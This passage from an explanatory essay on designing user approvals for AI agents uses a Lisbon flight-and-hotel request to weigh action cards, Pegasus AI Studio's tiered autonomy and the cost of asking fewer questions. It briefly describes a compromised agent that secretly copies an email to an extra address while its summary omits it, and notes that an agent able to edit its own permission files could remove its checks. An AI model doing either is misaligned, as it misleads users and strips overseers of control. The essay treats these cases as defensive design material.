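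The person also has to see the prepared action itself rather than the agent's description of it. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and a compromised agent adds a hidden copy to another address. The agent's summary leaves out the extra recipient, but a card generated from the actual email shows both addresses. Language models acting as approvers allowed the email when shown the summary and refused it when shown the card.

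Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built something similar for a browser agent. Their software reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form the agent is about to submit, displays them outside the web page, and checks them again at submission. In 24 test scenarios, most attacks succeeded without the card and none succeeded with it. But the study used simulated people to confirm actions, so it shows that the card contained the information needed to refuse and doesn't show whether a busy person would read it.

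Approving an exact object can also miss changes to other things that determine its effect. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) found that 296 of 542 commits (saved sets of changes to a project) left an approved file the same but changed other files that determine what it does. A booking can have the same problem if its description just says "standard terms apply" and the hotel then rewrites those terms, so the description has to include the terms themselves.

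Wang and colleagues describe an interface from the software company LangChain that lets the user approve an action, reject it, or edit it before approving. The Lisbon user could remove the insurance and approve the flight in one step. An edit is also good evidence that the user read at least part of the request.

### A tiered design in use

Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe a working system that already varies the gesture by capability. Scientists use it to build and run large computations on shared computers with the help of coding agents. The agents have the user's own identity and privileges, and never more. The system distinguishes three levels of autonomy: "assist", where the agent only proposes changes; "approve", where it works alone except for certain actions; and "autopilot", where it never asks. The default is "approve", which works like this:

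| What the agent wants to do | What the user must do |
|---|---|
| Read logs, events or documentation | Nothing |
| Edit files in the user's project and data folders | Nothing |
| Write anywhere else in the user's home folder | Confirm every time |
| Submit a computation to run | Confirm every time, even after turning off confirmation for routine commands |

Writing outside the project always requires confirmation because some of those files control the agent's permissions, and an agent that could edit them freely could remove the other checks. The rule for submissions fits the power-of-attorney approach, since a general decision to stop the agent from asking for confirmation doesn't cover submissions. The rule also makes sense on shared machines, where a bad submission uses computing time that other people are waiting for.

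In one case, the agent was helping to reconstruct the Event Horizon Telescope's images of a black hole, and two runs had failed. It read the logs without needing approval and found that some of the required software was missing. With the user's approval, it rebuilt that software and resubmitted the computation, and all 55 jobs succeeded. The repair took under an hour and required two messages from the user.

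The case shows that a few well-placed confirmations can leave an agent room to work, but not that these are the right ones. Thareja and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the case studies themselves and that the system's users so far have mainly been its developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software. They haven't moved any kind of action to "autopilot", because they first want evidence that agents can do it reliably without correction. After a repair, the system asks users whether the agent's suggestion worked, but this hadn't yet produced any feedback data for evaluation.

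### The Lisbon trip, act by act

The table applies these ideas to the request to "book my flight and hotel in Lisbon, up to $900". No study has tested this set of rules as a whole. The last column shows which parts are supported by research or existing law and which are judgments.

| Act | Least gesture that would do | Scope | Expiry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights and rooms | The typed request | Public listings | When the trip is booked | Evidence: nearly all surveyed developers were more willing to grant read-only access |
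| Look up the meeting's address in email | Connecting the inbox for this trip | Messages about the meeting; no sending | When the trip is booked | Evidence that many people resist giving agents their email; the scope is judgment |
| Book a flight and a refundable room, accepting ordinary terms | The typed request | One flight and one room, $900 in total, with the limit enforced outside the agent | On booking, or after a few days | Agency law supports accepting the terms; the rest is judgment |
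| Book a non-refundable room | Approval of the exact booking | The hotel, dates, terms and maximum price shown | 15 minutes, or when the dates or terms change | Evidence that people care about undoing mistakes; 15 minutes is judgment |
| Buy the $45 insurance | A separate "yes", such as ticking an empty box | That policy at that price | When the checkout ends | EU law requires an opt-in, and most of Yan's participants who approved each action refused similar insurance |
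| Check bank records | A request that names the account and the question | One balance, once | When the agent has the answer | Evidence that people guard sensitive data; the rest is judgment |
| Tell the colleague | Pressing "Send" on a draft | One message to one person | When the message is sent or the draft changes | Roesner and colleagues' survey supports tying access to the button; the rest is judgment |
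| Raise the $900 limit, or let another agent spend | A fingerprint or physical button press | The new amount, or the named agent | When the trip is booked | Judgment, by analogy with payment rules and powers of attorney |

The refundable booking is the most debatable entry. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the agent would list its assumptions and wait for a "yes" before booking anything. That is safer, but the user has already named the purchase and the limit and can cancel the room for free. The flight needs more care because many cheap fares are non-refundable, and those should be treated like the non-refundable room.

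### The case for asking less

Someone could accept this reasoning and still want fewer approvals, because frequent questions make people less attentive and lead some users to turn the checks off. The user can also miss the last cheap seat while the agent waits for an answer.

Some confirmation questions save users very little. As a rough calculation, suppose that 2% of an agent's hotel bookings are wrong and that users catch 13.6% of the mistakes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. Asking about a $300 non-refundable room then saves an average of about 80 cents. If the room is refundable and a mistake costs only $10 in trouble, asking saves less than 3 cents, and few people would want to answer a question for that. If users caught 90% of the mistakes, asking about the non-refundable room would save $5.40. The 2%, the $10 and the 90% are invented, but the comparison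 suggests that a product gains more from making rare questions effective than from adding new ones.

On this view, companies should spend less on approvals and more on undoing mistakes. An agent's provider could refund unwanted purchases under $50, choose refundable options by default and delay outgoing email for a minute so that the user can cancel it. This is a good argument for most small purchases, and probably for the insurance, provided the refund is easy to get. It is much weaker for acts that affect other people or reveal private data, because a refund doesn't help once the colleague has read the message.

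The agent can also ask fewer questions without being allowed to do more. It can skip the insurance, the bank records and the note to the colleague, and mention them in its summary in case the user wants them. The bank will usually decline a charge that the account can't cover, so the agent rarely needs to check the balance. If refundable options are available within the limit, the Lisbon user could type one sentence and answer no questions.
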